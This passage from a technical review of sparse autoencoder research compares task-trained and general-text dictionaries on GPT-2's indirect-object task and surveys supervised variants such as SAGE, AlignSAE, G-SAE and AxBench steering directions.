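Makelov and colleagues also trained task SAEs with directions frozen at random values. Edits made with these SAEs were much less effective than those made with ordinary task SAEs, and about as effective as those made with the web-text SAEs. A dictionary trained on 250 million activations from general text was therefore no better for controlling this task than one with random directions trained on 20,000 relevant sentences.

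This supports training on the text one cares about, but the two sets of SAEs also differ in width. The researchers could search less thoroughly for good settings for the web-text SAEs, which took more computing power, and many of those SAEs had few working latents. A better general dictionary might have done much better.

The two kinds of SAE looked more alike on interpretability. For each latent, the researchers searched for the description with the best F1 score among names, orders, combinations of the two, groups of names and the gender usually associated with a name. Both kinds had many high-scoring latents and a similar mix of descriptions. For instance, heads that copy the answer had latents for the other name. Keeping only the well-described latents of the task SAEs preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them did much of the damage of removing everything. For web-text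 SAEs, however, edits using the well-described latents still required changing many of them.

### A weaker variable hidden by a stronger one

In the queries of one name mover head, the task SAEs had a latent for almost every value of the other name but for very few values of the repeated name. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion. The head uses both variables, and removing either changed the logit difference by about 0.5. To get latents for more of the repeated names, the researchers tried up to 8,192 latents, 100,000 training sentences, penalties across a hundredfold range and up to 6,000 passes through the data. No SAE had latents for more than 22 of the 216 repeated names.

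The labelled vectors for the other name are slightly longer than those for the repeated name. To test whether this caused the gap, the researchers subtracted a growing fraction of the other name's vector from every activation and retrained the SAE. As this fraction grew, the SAE learned fewer latents for the other name and more for the repeated name. The effect also appeared in artificial activations made only of random vectors with the same two average lengths, although it faded when they accepted latents with lower F1 scores.

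A simplified calculation shows how a small difference in length can matter so much. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length $s$, and a latent of strength $f$ represents it. With the usual penalty, the cost is $(s-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = s - \lambda/2$. Without the latent, the cost is $s^2$. For any $s$ above $\lambda/2$, the latent therefore saves

$$s^2 - \left(\lambda s - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) = \left(s - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

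With $\lambda = 1.6$, representing a concept of length 1.0 reduces the loss by 0.04 per firing and one of length 1.2 reduces it by 0.16, so a 20% longer vector gives four times the reduction. This can't be the whole explanation, because the advantage shrinks as the penalty falls, yet low penalties didn't bring the repeated names back.

Narrowing the training text to IOI sentences doesn't help with this problem. The repeated name and the other name occur in the same sentences, so both firing rates rise by the same factor and the stronger variable keeps its advantage.

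### One variable spread over many latents

The order has only two values, so two latents should be enough to represent it, but the task SAEs used ten or more in the same queries. Each latent fired on a small group of sentences with the same order. The groups hardly overlapped, and the researchers found no clear meaning in them. This is an extreme case of feature splitting, and the same dictionaries still lacked latents for most of the repeated names.

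Overfitting to a small dataset doesn't seem to explain the splitting, because when Makelov and colleagues retrained with different starting weights or different sentences, the order latents resembled the earlier ones more than chance would predict. Their results on artificial two-cluster data, where a thousand random latents beat the ideal pair, suggest that the objective itself is the cause. Each cluster's centre lies at a distance of 2 from zero in 100 dimensions, and the points scatter around it with a variance of 1 in each dimension. The average squared length of an activation is therefore 104, and the direction through the two centres accounts for only 5 of that. Two latents along this direction can't reconstruct any of the other 99, whereas a thousand latents pointing in different directions can each recover some of it. The comparison holds with unlimited data, so collecting more sentences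 would not remove the incentive to split.

A dictionary may be more likely to learn narrow latents when its training text is narrow. Sentences with this structure are uncommon on the web, so an order latent would seldom fire there. In the IOI data, every sentence has one order or the other, and each order appears in half of them. A latent that covers only a tenth of the sentences with one order therefore still fires on 5% of all sentences. By the argument about firing rates, such a latent is worth learning even if it reduces the loss only slightly.

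Makelov and colleagues caution that splitting isn't necessarily a failure of the SAE. The model may represent something finer than the two-valued order, which would make the labels too coarse. Splitting is still a problem for anyone who wants to change the order in every sentence by adjusting one latent.

### Better SAEs, and a different verdict

The first comparison used basic SAEs with little tuning. A month later, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) reported in *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* that this comparison had been unfair to SAEs. They improved the training, added gated SAEs (which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly), and for each location picked the SAE whose edits came closest to the target activations. The best SAEs trained on IOI sentences then nearly matched the labelled dictionary while exchanging only two latents per edit. TopK SAEs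 limited to three active latents did better in most comparisons.

This changes the conclusion about task SAEs, but the labels helped produce the improvement. The choice among 56 candidates per location used pairs of sentences that differ in one known variable, and the limit of three latents came from the labelled dictionary. Someone studying a task with unknown variables would have neither. The follow-up offers sparsity as one substitute. Sparser SAEs tended to give better edits, and L0 predicted edit quality more reliably than the share of the logit difference that the reconstruction recovered.

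The SAEs probably still over-split the order. Their directions for the other name were similar to the labelled ones, but their directions for the order were much less similar, and the researchers suspect that the SAEs were dividing it among several latents. An editing test doesn't penalise this, because the search can pick a different order latent for each sentence. Edits got noticeably worse when the search had to choose latents by how well they matched the variable's value.

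The revised edition of *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) accordingly describes some gated and TopK SAEs as competitive with the labelled dictionary. Those SAEs were trained on the task, so this doesn't reverse the finding about web text.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained another SAE on this task in GPT-2 Small, using only 16 names, and found that what latents responded to often did not match their effect on the answer. Some latents fired far more strongly for one name than for others. Removing one lowered the model's preference for that name by about 0.7 logits, but with fifteen removed together the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly. Those fifteen explained 31% of the variance and the full SAE 99.7%, so most of the variance lay outside the latents obviously connected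 to the task. More selective latents also tended to have smaller effects (correlation −0.56). Rewording the prompts left the latents firing on much the same names but substantially reduced their effect on the answer. The most important attention head kept its effect, which suggests that the model was still using the same mechanism and the SAE's latents had become a worse description of it.

### SAGE: other tasks and wider dictionaries

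Building the labelled dictionary required Wang and colleagues' detailed study of GPT-2 Small. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, automated the step of finding where a model uses each variable. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one variable and estimated how much the logit difference would change if they replaced a head's output $\mathbf{e}$ with its output $\mathbf{e}'$ on the altered sentence:

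$$\Delta L \approx (\mathbf{e}' - \mathbf{e}) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{g}')$$

Here $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{g}'$ are the gradients of the logit difference in the two runs. The formula scores every connection between heads at once, whereas testing them directly would take a separate run for each. Venhoff and colleagues kept the connections with the largest effects and computed labelled vectors at those connections by least squares, with adjustable strengths. They also took a public SAE for a whole layer, selected the active latents that best aligned with the head's output and refitted their strengths, which avoided training an SAE for each head.

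On IOI, their labelled dictionary scored above 0.95 on both sufficiency and necessity, and more than 90% of its edits succeeded. They then tested an induction task, in which the model continues a repeated pattern of names, on GPT-2 Small, Pythia 70M and Gemma-2-2B. The variables were the name to predict, the name before it and their order. The labelled dictionary scored above 0.9 in all three models, and more than 80% of its edits succeeded.

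The public SAEs, all trained on general text, did much worse. On IOI, swapping 16 latents hardly changed the model's predictions when the target was the repeated name or the order, even in a dictionary of 128,000 latents. Greater width helped in other cases, such as the induction task in Gemma, where the dictionary with 65,000 latents made the correct edit in 25% of examples after two swaps, against about 5% for the one with 16,000. With 16 swaps, the Gemma dictionaries succeeded in 40% to 50% of examples in the most responsive group of connections.

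These results agree with the earlier finding about web-text SAEs. Other teams had trained these SAEs for general use, so poor tuning is less likely to be the only cause of the shortfall. But a layer's SAE learns to reconstruct the sum of many heads' outputs, and Venhoff and colleagues applied it to one head at a time, which could explain part of the shortfall. The tests also used only ten names, and the method of choosing locations favours places where changing a variable has a large effect, which is where a labelled edit is most likely to work. The largest model they tested has about 2 billion parameters, although their stated aim is to scale to frontier models.

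### Does the model use these variables?

The labelled dictionary is a fair standard for judging an SAE only if GPT-2 Small computes with the repeated name, the other name and their order. If the model uses other variables, an SAE could find those and still score badly. Wang and colleagues identified the three variables by intervening on the model, so that evidence doesn't depend on the dictionary. Tests of the dictionary also show that three vectors per activation are enough for the task, that little useful information remains in the reconstruction error, and that swapping one vector has nearly the same effect as swapping in real activations.

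Labels that look natural to a person can fail these tests. Makelov and colleagues tried labelling each sentence by its first, second and third names. These labels contain the same information as the successful ones, since the third name shows which of the first two is repeated, but the resulting dictionary approximated the model's behaviour poorly. This is probably because repetition is a relation between names, and a sum of one vector per name can't represent it unless the model has already computed the relation.

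They can't single out one set of labels, however. Makelov and colleagues also used a dictionary with a separate latent for each combination of name and order, such as "Mary is the other name and comes first". Any reconstruction with three latents can be rewritten with two, by giving each name half of the order vector $\mathbf{p}$:

$$\underbrace{\left(\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{p}\right)}_{\text{Mary, other, first}} + \underbrace{\left(\mathbf{u}_{\text{John}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{p}\right)}_{\text{John, repeated, second}} = \mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{John}} + \mathbf{p}$$

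The two dictionaries gave almost the same reconstructions. The fitted combined vectors behaved much as this formula predicts, which suggests that the order is a separate component. But the combined version needs only two active latents, so a penalty on the number of active latents would favour it even if the model keeps the order separate.

A model could also represent a name as a large vector for its usual gender plus a small correction for the individual name. Editing a name would then take two swaps, and the individual latents could point in different directions from the labelled ones. Or each latent could cover a small group of names, with overlapping groups, so that two or three active latents together identify one name. Makelov and colleagues think their SAEs resemble this last arrangement most. For example, one latent in a task SAE fired when the other name began with E. On web text,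 it fired before words beginning with E, so it seems to be part of a more general copying mechanism that the labels for individual names don't cover. The gated SAEs, which edited better than the basic ones, were also slightly less similar to the labelled vectors, which may mean that they captured structure the labels don't cover.

The IOI task is an unusually favourable case for labels. It has only a few variables, all discrete, and researchers can generate thousands of sentences in which those variables vary independently. By contrast, a variable such as whether a user is being sarcastic has no agreed list of values, and nobody can change it in a sentence without changing something else. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one task in one model, and that choosing the variables for another task could take a lot of work.

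The labelled dictionary still produced one result that its labels didn't specify. In the name mover head with the missing latents, the query and the key for the other name interacted negatively, which reduced the head's attention to the correct answer as well as to the repeated name. The head had to rely on the order of the names to tell them apart. The two name movers in the previous layer didn't show this effect, and this head used the information about the other name in their outputs. The original account of the circuit didn't include this step.

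## Reserving latents for labelled concepts

The labelled dictionary for the IOI task contained only variables that researchers already knew, while the SAEs compared with it were trained without labels. Signal-processing researchers had combined the two approaches years before this work on language models, in dictionaries of small image patterns. *Supervised Dictionary Learning* (Mairal et al., 2008) trained a dictionary and a classifier together, so that the few patterns active on an image could be used both to reconstruct it and to predict its class. Label-consistent K-SVD (Jiang, Lin and Davis, 2011) assigned each pattern to a class in advance and penalised the use of that pattern on images from other classes. Recent work on language models labels only a handful of latents and trains the rest without labels.

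### Why a few labels help

Many different dictionaries fit the same activations about equally well, as Paulo and Belrose's differing training runs showed. Reconstruction and sparsity don't determine which of these dictionaries matches the concepts people care about, and sometimes they favour one that doesn't.

Suppose a model represents coloured shapes by adding a colour vector to a shape vector, where all the vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. One dictionary has latents for red, blue, square and circle. Another has latents for red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Both can rebuild each activation perfectly, the first from two latents with strength 1 each and the second from one latent with strength $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The usual penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths, is $2\lambda$ per token for the first dictionary and $1.41\lambda$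 for the second. Ordinary training therefore favours the second, which has no latent for red.

Now suppose we label the red examples and add a loss that requires one particular latent to predict this label. No single latent in the second dictionary can do that. If the new loss outweighs the difference of $0.59\lambda$, a dictionary with a latent for red has the lower total loss. The label also affects the unlabelled latents, because a latent for red squares would now add the colour a second time. But the colour label doesn't help determine how the dictionary should divide up unrelated material.

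People who want to change a model often have such labels. As Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) point out in *ClasSAE*, anyone who wants to make a model forget a category already knows which category it is. They also suspect that the lack of an outside signal causes some of the known failures of SAEs, such as absorption and differences between runs, but they did not test this directly.

### AlignSAE: six labelled latents and 100,000 free ones

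For *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) invented 1,000 people with six facts each: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to memorise the biographies and answer questions about them, then froze the model. Their dictionary has 100,000 free latents and one labelled latent, or "concept slot", for each kind of fact. The dictionary takes as input the activation at the last token of the question, just before the model answers.

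The training loss has five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Squared error between the activation and its reconstruction | 1 |
| Sparsity | The average strength of the free latents | 0.001 |
| Binding | A labelled latent that is weak, compared with the other five, on questions about its own kind of fact | 1 |
| Decorrelation | Free latents whose strengths rise and fall with those of labelled latents | 0.01 |
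| Value | Failure to predict the answer's first token from the right labelled latent | 0.5 |

Write $f_r$ for the strength of the labelled latent for relation $r$ (the kind of fact asked about) and $f_j$ for a free latent. The binding and decorrelation terms are then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bind}} = -\log\frac{e^{f_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{f_{r'}}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\perp} = \sum_{r}\sum_{j} \text{cov}(f_r, f_j)^2$$

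If the right labelled latent has strength 3, another has strength 1 and the other four are at 0, the fraction inside the logarithm is about 0.75 and the binding loss is about 0.29. Adding 5 to all six strengths would leave the loss unchanged. The binding term therefore requires the right latent to be stronger than the others, but the others don't have to be zero.

The decorrelation term is meant to keep information about the relation out of the free latents. The value term is meant to make a labelled latent useful for answering the question as well as for identifying its type. Oddly, it does this by having a small network predict the first token of the answer from a single number, the latent's strength. For these predictions to be accurate, the strength would have to vary with the person's particular university or employer, so it would no longer cleanly measure whether the question is about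 a university.

Yang and colleagues train the dictionary in two stages, which they compare to pretraining and fine-tuning a language model. The dictionary first learns mainly to reconstruct activations, and in the second stage all the terms apply. They found that imposing the labels from the beginning made the labelled latents unstable and the free ones redundant. Without the first stage, the summed squared covariance between free latents was 157.8 instead of 4.76.

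### Reading and switching the relation

Yang and colleagues trained on two phrasings of each question and tested on two others. For example, they trained on "When was … born?" and tested on "What is …'s birth date?". They repeated the experiment at all 12 layers of GPT-2. The table compares the first layer with layer 6, which gave the best results overall.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Right labelled latent strongest, training phrasings | 0.232 | 1.000 |
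| Right labelled latent strongest, new phrasings | 0.165 | 0.912 |
| Successful swaps | 0.040 | 0.850 |

Guessing among six relations would give 0.167, so layer 0 is no better than chance on new phrasings. This is unsurprising, because the activation comes from the end of the question, and little information from the earlier words can have reached that position by the first layer. The reconstruction error was about 1,100 times as large at layer 6 as at layer 0, but Yang and colleagues did not divide it by the variance of the activations, so the two errors can't be compared.

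The swap test checks whether a labelled latent's direction affects the answer. The researchers ask about one fact, add the direction for another fact with strength $\alpha$, and count a success if the model gives the same person's value for the second fact. For example, when they asked where a man went to college and added the birth-date direction, the model gave his date of birth. At layer 6, swaps succeeded 54% of the time with $\alpha = 1$, 85% with $\alpha = 2$ and 23% with $\alpha = 10$. About three quarters of the failures at $\alpha = 2$ were still answers of the right kind, such as a wrong university.

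Removing parts of the loss shows which terms the swaps depend on. Success was 0.847 with the full loss, 0.053 without binding and 0.046 without decorrelation. The first drop is easy to explain, because without binding nothing ties a particular latent to a relation. The second is less obvious, but there is a likely explanation in how the decoder learns. The binding term trains only the encoder. The direction $\mathbf{d}_r$ that the swap adds comes entirely from the reconstruction term. With everything else fixed, the best direction is

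$$\mathbf{d}_r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_r\,\mathbf{e}_{-r}]}{\mathbb{E}[f_r^2]}$$

where $\mathbf{e}_{-r}$ is the part of the activation that the offset and the other latents leave unexplained. If 100,000 free latents already reconstruct the relation, $\mathbf{e}_{-r}$ contains almost nothing about it. The labelled latent can then identify the relation perfectly and still have a useless direction. Decorrelation keeps the free latents from tracking the relation, so the labelled latent has to supply it.

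Yang and colleagues also report a swap success rate of 94.8%, but without a table, a value of $\alpha$ or a sample size. The 84.7% figure has much better support. Their error breakdown at $\alpha = 2$ lists 154 failures and a 15% error rate, which implies roughly 1,000 swaps. A success rate of 94.8% over that many swaps would have left about 52 failures. The higher figure could come from a different procedure, because the paper describes two. One adds the new direction to the activation, while the other sets the original labelled latent to zero, turns on the new one and replaces the activation with the resulting reconstruction. The paper also gives two training schedules, 50 epochs followed by 100 in one place and 100 followed by 500 in another. It doesn't connect the 94.8% to any of these, so 84.7% is the better number to use.

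The test for side effects is weak. A language model rated passages on a scale of 1 to 5 and gave steered text about the same fluency score as unsteered text. But the unsteered text scored 1.0 for coherence, the lowest possible rating, so steering could not have made that score worse.

### Is a labelled latent more than a probe?

Yang and colleagues attribute the one-to-one mapping to supervision, because ordinary training does not push any latent to match exactly one concept. A linear probe also learns its concept from labels. Before negative values are set to zero, each labelled latent's strength is a linear function of the activation, and the binding term is the standard loss for training a multiclass linear classifier. An accuracy of 1.00 therefore shows that a linear classifier can read the relation from the activation at layer 6, which a probe would also show without 100,000 other latents.

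The labelled latents are also less separate from one another than an accuracy of 1.00 suggests. Yang and colleagues measured how much more the most informative labelled latent reveals about a relation than the second most informative, as a share of the total uncertainty about that relation. If each latent fired only on its own relation and all six relations were equally common, this share would be about 0.93. The measured average was 0.173, compared with 0.000 for an ordinary SAE. This measure ignores how strongly a latent fires, so weak activations of the other labelled latents count as much as strong ones. Another of their measures accounts for strength, and it shows that nearly all the average activation for each relation falls on a single latent from the middle layers onwards.

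Unlike a probe, a labelled latent has a decoder direction to add during a swap. Testing whether the dictionary improves on simpler methods would require comparing each relation's decoder direction with a difference-in-means direction calculated from the same labelled questions.

The paper includes a comparison with a linear probe only for a harder task, in which the model follows two relations in a row, such as "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?". There are 20 relations, and the model has to name the intermediate person before the final one. The labelled latents identified the relations perfectly on this task, but the best swap success rate was 7.86%, compared with 1.5% to 2.7% for an ordinary SAE. Yang and colleagues conclude that binding a latent to a concept does not guarantee control over the model. They think the swap fails because it changes the activation at only one position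 in one layer, while the model also uses earlier positions to find the final person.

They also trained a dictionary for 91 relations from FB15K, a public database of facts. The correct labelled latent was strongest for 98.7% of questions with the training phrasings and 75.7% of questions with new phrasings. Guessing would give about 1%. The relations with the lowest accuracy had only four or six examples. The identification therefore scales to more concepts, but these results don't include swaps.

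### G-SAE: a separate switch for each concept

The binding term in AlignSAE makes the labelled latents compete, so it suits questions about one relation at a time but wouldn't suit a text that is both toxic and written in Shakespearean English. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) introduced the guided SAE (G-SAE), in which several labelled latents can be active at once.

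Their dictionaries have 24,576 latents, of which the 2,048 strongest stay active on each token, and they read activations after the 3rd or 11th layer of Llama 3 8B. A sigmoid function converts strengths to values between 0 and 1, so that a labelled latent can express how present its concept is. Read literally, their formula gives a value of 0.5 to all the latents that are switched off, so the sigmoid presumably applies only to those that stay on. With labels $y_i$ for $m$ concepts, the conditioning loss is

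$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{c}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[y_i\log f_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-f_i)\big]$$

This is the loss used in logistic regression, so here too each labelled latent amounts to a linear probe built into the encoder. Härle and colleagues give this loss the same weight as the reconstruction loss. The labels cover toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers. When only the passage as a whole is labelled, every token in it gets that label, including the harmless words in a toxic passage. Härle and colleagues expect the resulting label noise to average out over many tokens.

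They also designed a score for monosemanticity, the property of representing exactly one concept. A decision tree, a classifier that applies one yes-or-no test after another, first finds the single latent that best detects the concept. Call its accuracy $a_0$. Removing that latent and repeating the search gives $a_1$, the accuracy of the next best one. Finally, $\bar{g}$ is the average gain in accuracy over $a_0$ as the tree uses more latents. The score is

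$$\text{FMS} = a_0 \times \frac{2(a_0 - a_1) + (1 - \bar{g})}{2}$$

A perfect latent has $a_0 = 1$, $a_1 = 0.5$ and $\bar{g} = 0$, which gives a score of 1. A dictionary with no trace of the concept still scores $0.5 \times (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25$, because its accuracy is 0.5 however many latents the tree uses. The ordinary SAEs in the table score only slightly higher, although they do contain the concepts, spread over many latents. To match the accuracy of one labelled latent, the tree needed 41 of their latents on average, and more than 750 for some kinds of private information.

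| Concept | Score, ordinary SAE | Score, G-SAE | Best single latent, ordinary SAE | Labelled latent, G-SAE | Next best latent, G-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Private information | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

The last three columns are accuracies, and I calculated the last one from the published scores. In every case the assigned latent was the best detector, so the labels worked as intended. But the next best latent in G-SAE was about as accurate as the best one in an ordinary SAE. The conditioning loss gave the dictionary a better latent for the concept without removing the concept from the rest of the dictionary. The drop in accuracy after removing the labelled latent, which Härle and colleagues read as evidence that the latent isolates the concept, is large mainly because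 that latent is so accurate. Setting the toxicity latent to zero will leave much of the information about toxicity in place.

### Steering with G-SAE, and its cost

To steer the model, Härle and colleagues add the labelled latent's decoder direction to the activation, scaled to the activation's length. They steer towards less toxicity, more Shakespearean style, both at once, or less private information. Their success rate is the average of a concept classifier's output and a language model's rating of grammar and coherence.

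| Method | Toxicity | Shakespearean style | Both | Private information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Difference vector | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| G-SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The difference vector is computed directly from labelled examples, without a dictionary. G-SAE clearly beats it on style and private information, beats it by one point on toxicity, and only matches it when steering two concepts. Härle and colleagues attribute the toxicity result to G-SAE's ability to adjust the steering to how strongly the concept is already present. But they define this adjustment only for steering several concepts at once, so it can't explain a result for one concept.

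Developers can also add labels to a dictionary after ordinary training. On all three datasets, this gave higher monosemanticity scores than using the labels from the start, but it worsened reconstruction. Loss recovered fell from 0.991 to about 0.977 for toxicity and style, and to 0.897 for the 24 kinds of private information. The 0.897 figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that guidance doesn't affect a pretrained dictionary's abilities, although G-SAE matched ordinary SAEs on the SAEBench tests.

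Härle and colleagues ran their main experiments on a model about 65 times the size of GPT-2 and also applied the method to other models, including Llama 3 70B. They list the need for labels during training as a limitation and think supervising many concepts could quickly become impractical.

### Variants with shared or added concepts

ClasSAE doesn't reserve a latent for each concept. It learns a table $M$ in which $M_{ic}$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which latent $i$ belongs to class $c$. The table has a fixed total budget, so a latent can't belong to every class for free. For an image with $k$ active latents, the score for class $c$ is

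$$s_c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i\,M_{ic}$$

where $p_i$ is close to 1 for active latents and close to 0 for the rest. If 30 of an image's 40 active latents belong fully to "Siamese cat" and the others not at all, the score for that class is 0.75. Training raises the score of the correct class, which changes both the table and the encoder. A latent for fur could then belong to many animals, while one for a particular breed belongs to a single class.

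Stępień and colleagues tested this on the image models CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv3, not language models. Their analysis also brings back the problem of rare concepts. For a fixed encoder, the best table allocates its whole budget to the combinations of latent and class that occur most often, so latents that fire rarely would lose their labels. They didn't see this happen in practice and aren't sure why.

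Graph-regularised SAEs (2025) are designed so that a safety concept such as refusal can form a coherent pattern over several latents, rather than being held in one. They add a penalty based on a graph of which neurons tend to be active together. The method was tested on language models including Llama 3.

Kulkarni (2026), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, starts with a trained dictionary, removes latents that are hard to interpret or steer with, and adds units for concepts the user chooses. The paper works with models that generate images or combine images with language. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* uses a few labelled examples to pull concepts towards directions fixed in advance, so that those directions can be deleted later. Its experiments use small structured autoencoders.

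### What the free latents hold

Anything unexpected would have to appear in the free latents, but Yang and colleagues did not interpret any of them. They measured how well these latents helped to reconstruct activations and how much the latents varied together.

There may be little to find in this dictionary. A thousand people, six relations and two phrasings give at most 12,000 training questions, each with one activation, so there were more than eight free latents for every example. The sparsity penalty was also very weak. Yang and colleagues average the squared error over 768 dimensions and the strengths over 100,000 latents. In a loss that sums both, as most SAE losses do, their weight of 0.001 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.000008. The penalty therefore did little to keep the free latents inactive. The ordinary SAE they used for comparison spread each relation over hundreds or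 thousands of latents, which may be partly due to this setup and not just the absence of labels.

G-SAE learns its free latents from broader text. Removing the five best latents for toxicity lowered accuracy about twice as much as removing only the best one. Härle and colleagues interpret this as a sign that several latents detect parts of the concept, and they suggest separate labels for parts such as hate speech and profanity. If they are right, the free latents had begun to divide a category that had a single label. That would be a small example of people learning about their own label from a partly labelled dictionary, though the ordinary SAE showed a similar pattern for toxicity.

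The decorrelation term in AlignSAE would make this kind of finding less likely. Suppose that a dictionary has a labelled latent for deception, and that the model also represents a particular kind of deception, such as flattering a user to avoid an argument. A free latent for flattery would tend to fire when the deception latent does, so the loss would penalise it. The penalty is small, and a strong enough concept could overcome it, but it falls on the free latents most closely related to the concepts people are studying. Kulkarni's pruning has a similar risk, because a latent that nobody can interpret yet might still represent something real.

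The monosemanticity score cannot be used to examine free latents, because it needs labelled examples of a concept to rate a latent. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither labels nor a separate embedding model, so it could in principle rate every latent in a dictionary. Its experiments cover image models and models that combine images with text.

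## Learning one direction for each named concept

A dictionary can also have no free latents. Makelov and colleagues built one by hand for a single task. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) scaled the idea to 16,000 concepts, starting with only a short description of each. They trained one direction per concept on labelled examples, a method they call supervised dictionary learning.

"Dictionary" has a looser meaning here because the directions don't have to add up to an activation. L0 and variance explained therefore don't apply, and the concepts don't compete for a limited number of places. Adding a concept only requires training one more vector, without changing the others.

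### From a description to labelled examples

For each concept, Wu and colleagues use 144 training examples, each an instruction with a reply. For the positive half, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini classifies the concept as ordinary text, code or mathematics, then answers instructions of that kind while working the concept into its replies. For the negative half, the model under study answers ordinary instructions with nothing added, and the same negatives are used for every concept.

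The test set also has hard negatives. To make them, gpt-4o-mini lists words related to the concept, looks for an unrelated meaning of each, and writes replies that use the word in that sense. For a concept about rivers, this could be a reply about a bank that lends money (an invented example). The generated training text costs about $0.008 per concept, or roughly $130 for all 16,000.

Different models wrote the positive and negative training examples, so a detector could partly learn to tell gpt-4o-mini's prose from Gemma's. Wu and colleagues included a classifier that only counts words, which can exploit this kind of bias, and its average AUROC was surprisingly high, at 0.914.

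### Training one vector to detect and to steer

Their new method is rank-1 representation fine-tuning (ReFT-r1). It learns a single vector $\mathbf{w}$ of length 1 for each concept. The detection score of token $t$ is

$$s_t = \max(0,\ \mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{w})$$

where $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the activation. During training, the method also adds the same vector to every activation in the text:

$$\mathbf{x}'_t = \mathbf{x}_t + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }k} s_j\Big)\,\mathbf{w}$$

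The bracket is the average of the $k$ highest detection scores. If four tokens score 0, 1, 6 and 2 and $k$ is 2, the method adds $4\mathbf{w}$ to each of them. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\ \text{prompt},\ \mathbf{x}\rightarrow\mathbf{x}') \;+\; \lambda\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{top }k} s_j$$

The first term is the steered model's error in predicting the example's reply $y$, and the second penalises detection scores outside the top $k$.

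The loss has no separate term for the labels, so they presumably affect training through the replies. On a positive example, the reply contains the concept, so training favours a vector that scores high and pushes the model towards the concept. On a negative example, the reply is what the model wrote without steering, so steering is likely to make it less probable, and the best score is close to zero. Ordinary SAE training does not measure how adding a latent's direction changes the model's output.

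After training, Wu and colleagues steer with $\mathbf{w}$, choosing the strength separately for each concept. Stacking the vectors gives a dictionary as large as an ordinary SAE's. They released two such dictionaries, one made with ReFT-r1 and one with difference-in-means directions.

### Detection and steering on 500 concepts

The main experiment covers 500 concepts in each of four settings: layers 10 and 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B version. The model answers ten instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. A language model gives each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, addressing the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent, relevant reply that leaves out the concept scores 0. Half of the instructions are used to choose the strength and the other half to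 measure the result.

The SAE latents come from Gemma Scope. The table gives averages over the four settings.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning, all weights (2B only, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
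| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen on the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoReFT and LoRA are fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of parameters. For the prompting score, the researchers have a language model write a steering prompt for the concept, then put that prompt before each instruction.

Difference in means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 are statistically indistinguishable at detecting concepts, so simple methods are as hard to beat here as they were on harmful requests. The methods differ much more at steering. The linear probe is among the best detectors but steers worse than an SAE latent, so a direction that detects a concept reliably can be nearly useless for steering the model toward it.

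ReFT-r1 is by far the best steering method that adds a fixed vector, but Wu and colleagues call it competitive with prompting only on the smaller model. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model. ReFT-r1's best score was 0.63 on both, and it scored only 0.40 at layer 31 of the 9B model.

### Where the names came from

The 500 concepts are a sample of the labels on Gemma Scope's latents. Wu and colleagues collected these labels in November 2024 from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatic descriptions of dictionary latents. Either gpt-3.5-turbo or gpt-4o-mini wrote most of them. The supervised method therefore learned concepts taken from the same unsupervised dictionary that the benchmark compared it with.

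This affects the comparison because a bad label lowers the SAE's score but not ReFT-r1's. Suppose a latent fires on chemical suffixes but is labelled "medical terms". When both methods are tested on medical terms, ReFT-r1 does well because it was trained on examples of them, while the latent fails, although it may detect suffixes well. The SAE's score of 0.695 therefore measures the latents and their labels together. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels lean towards single words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this explains at least part of the SAE's poor results.

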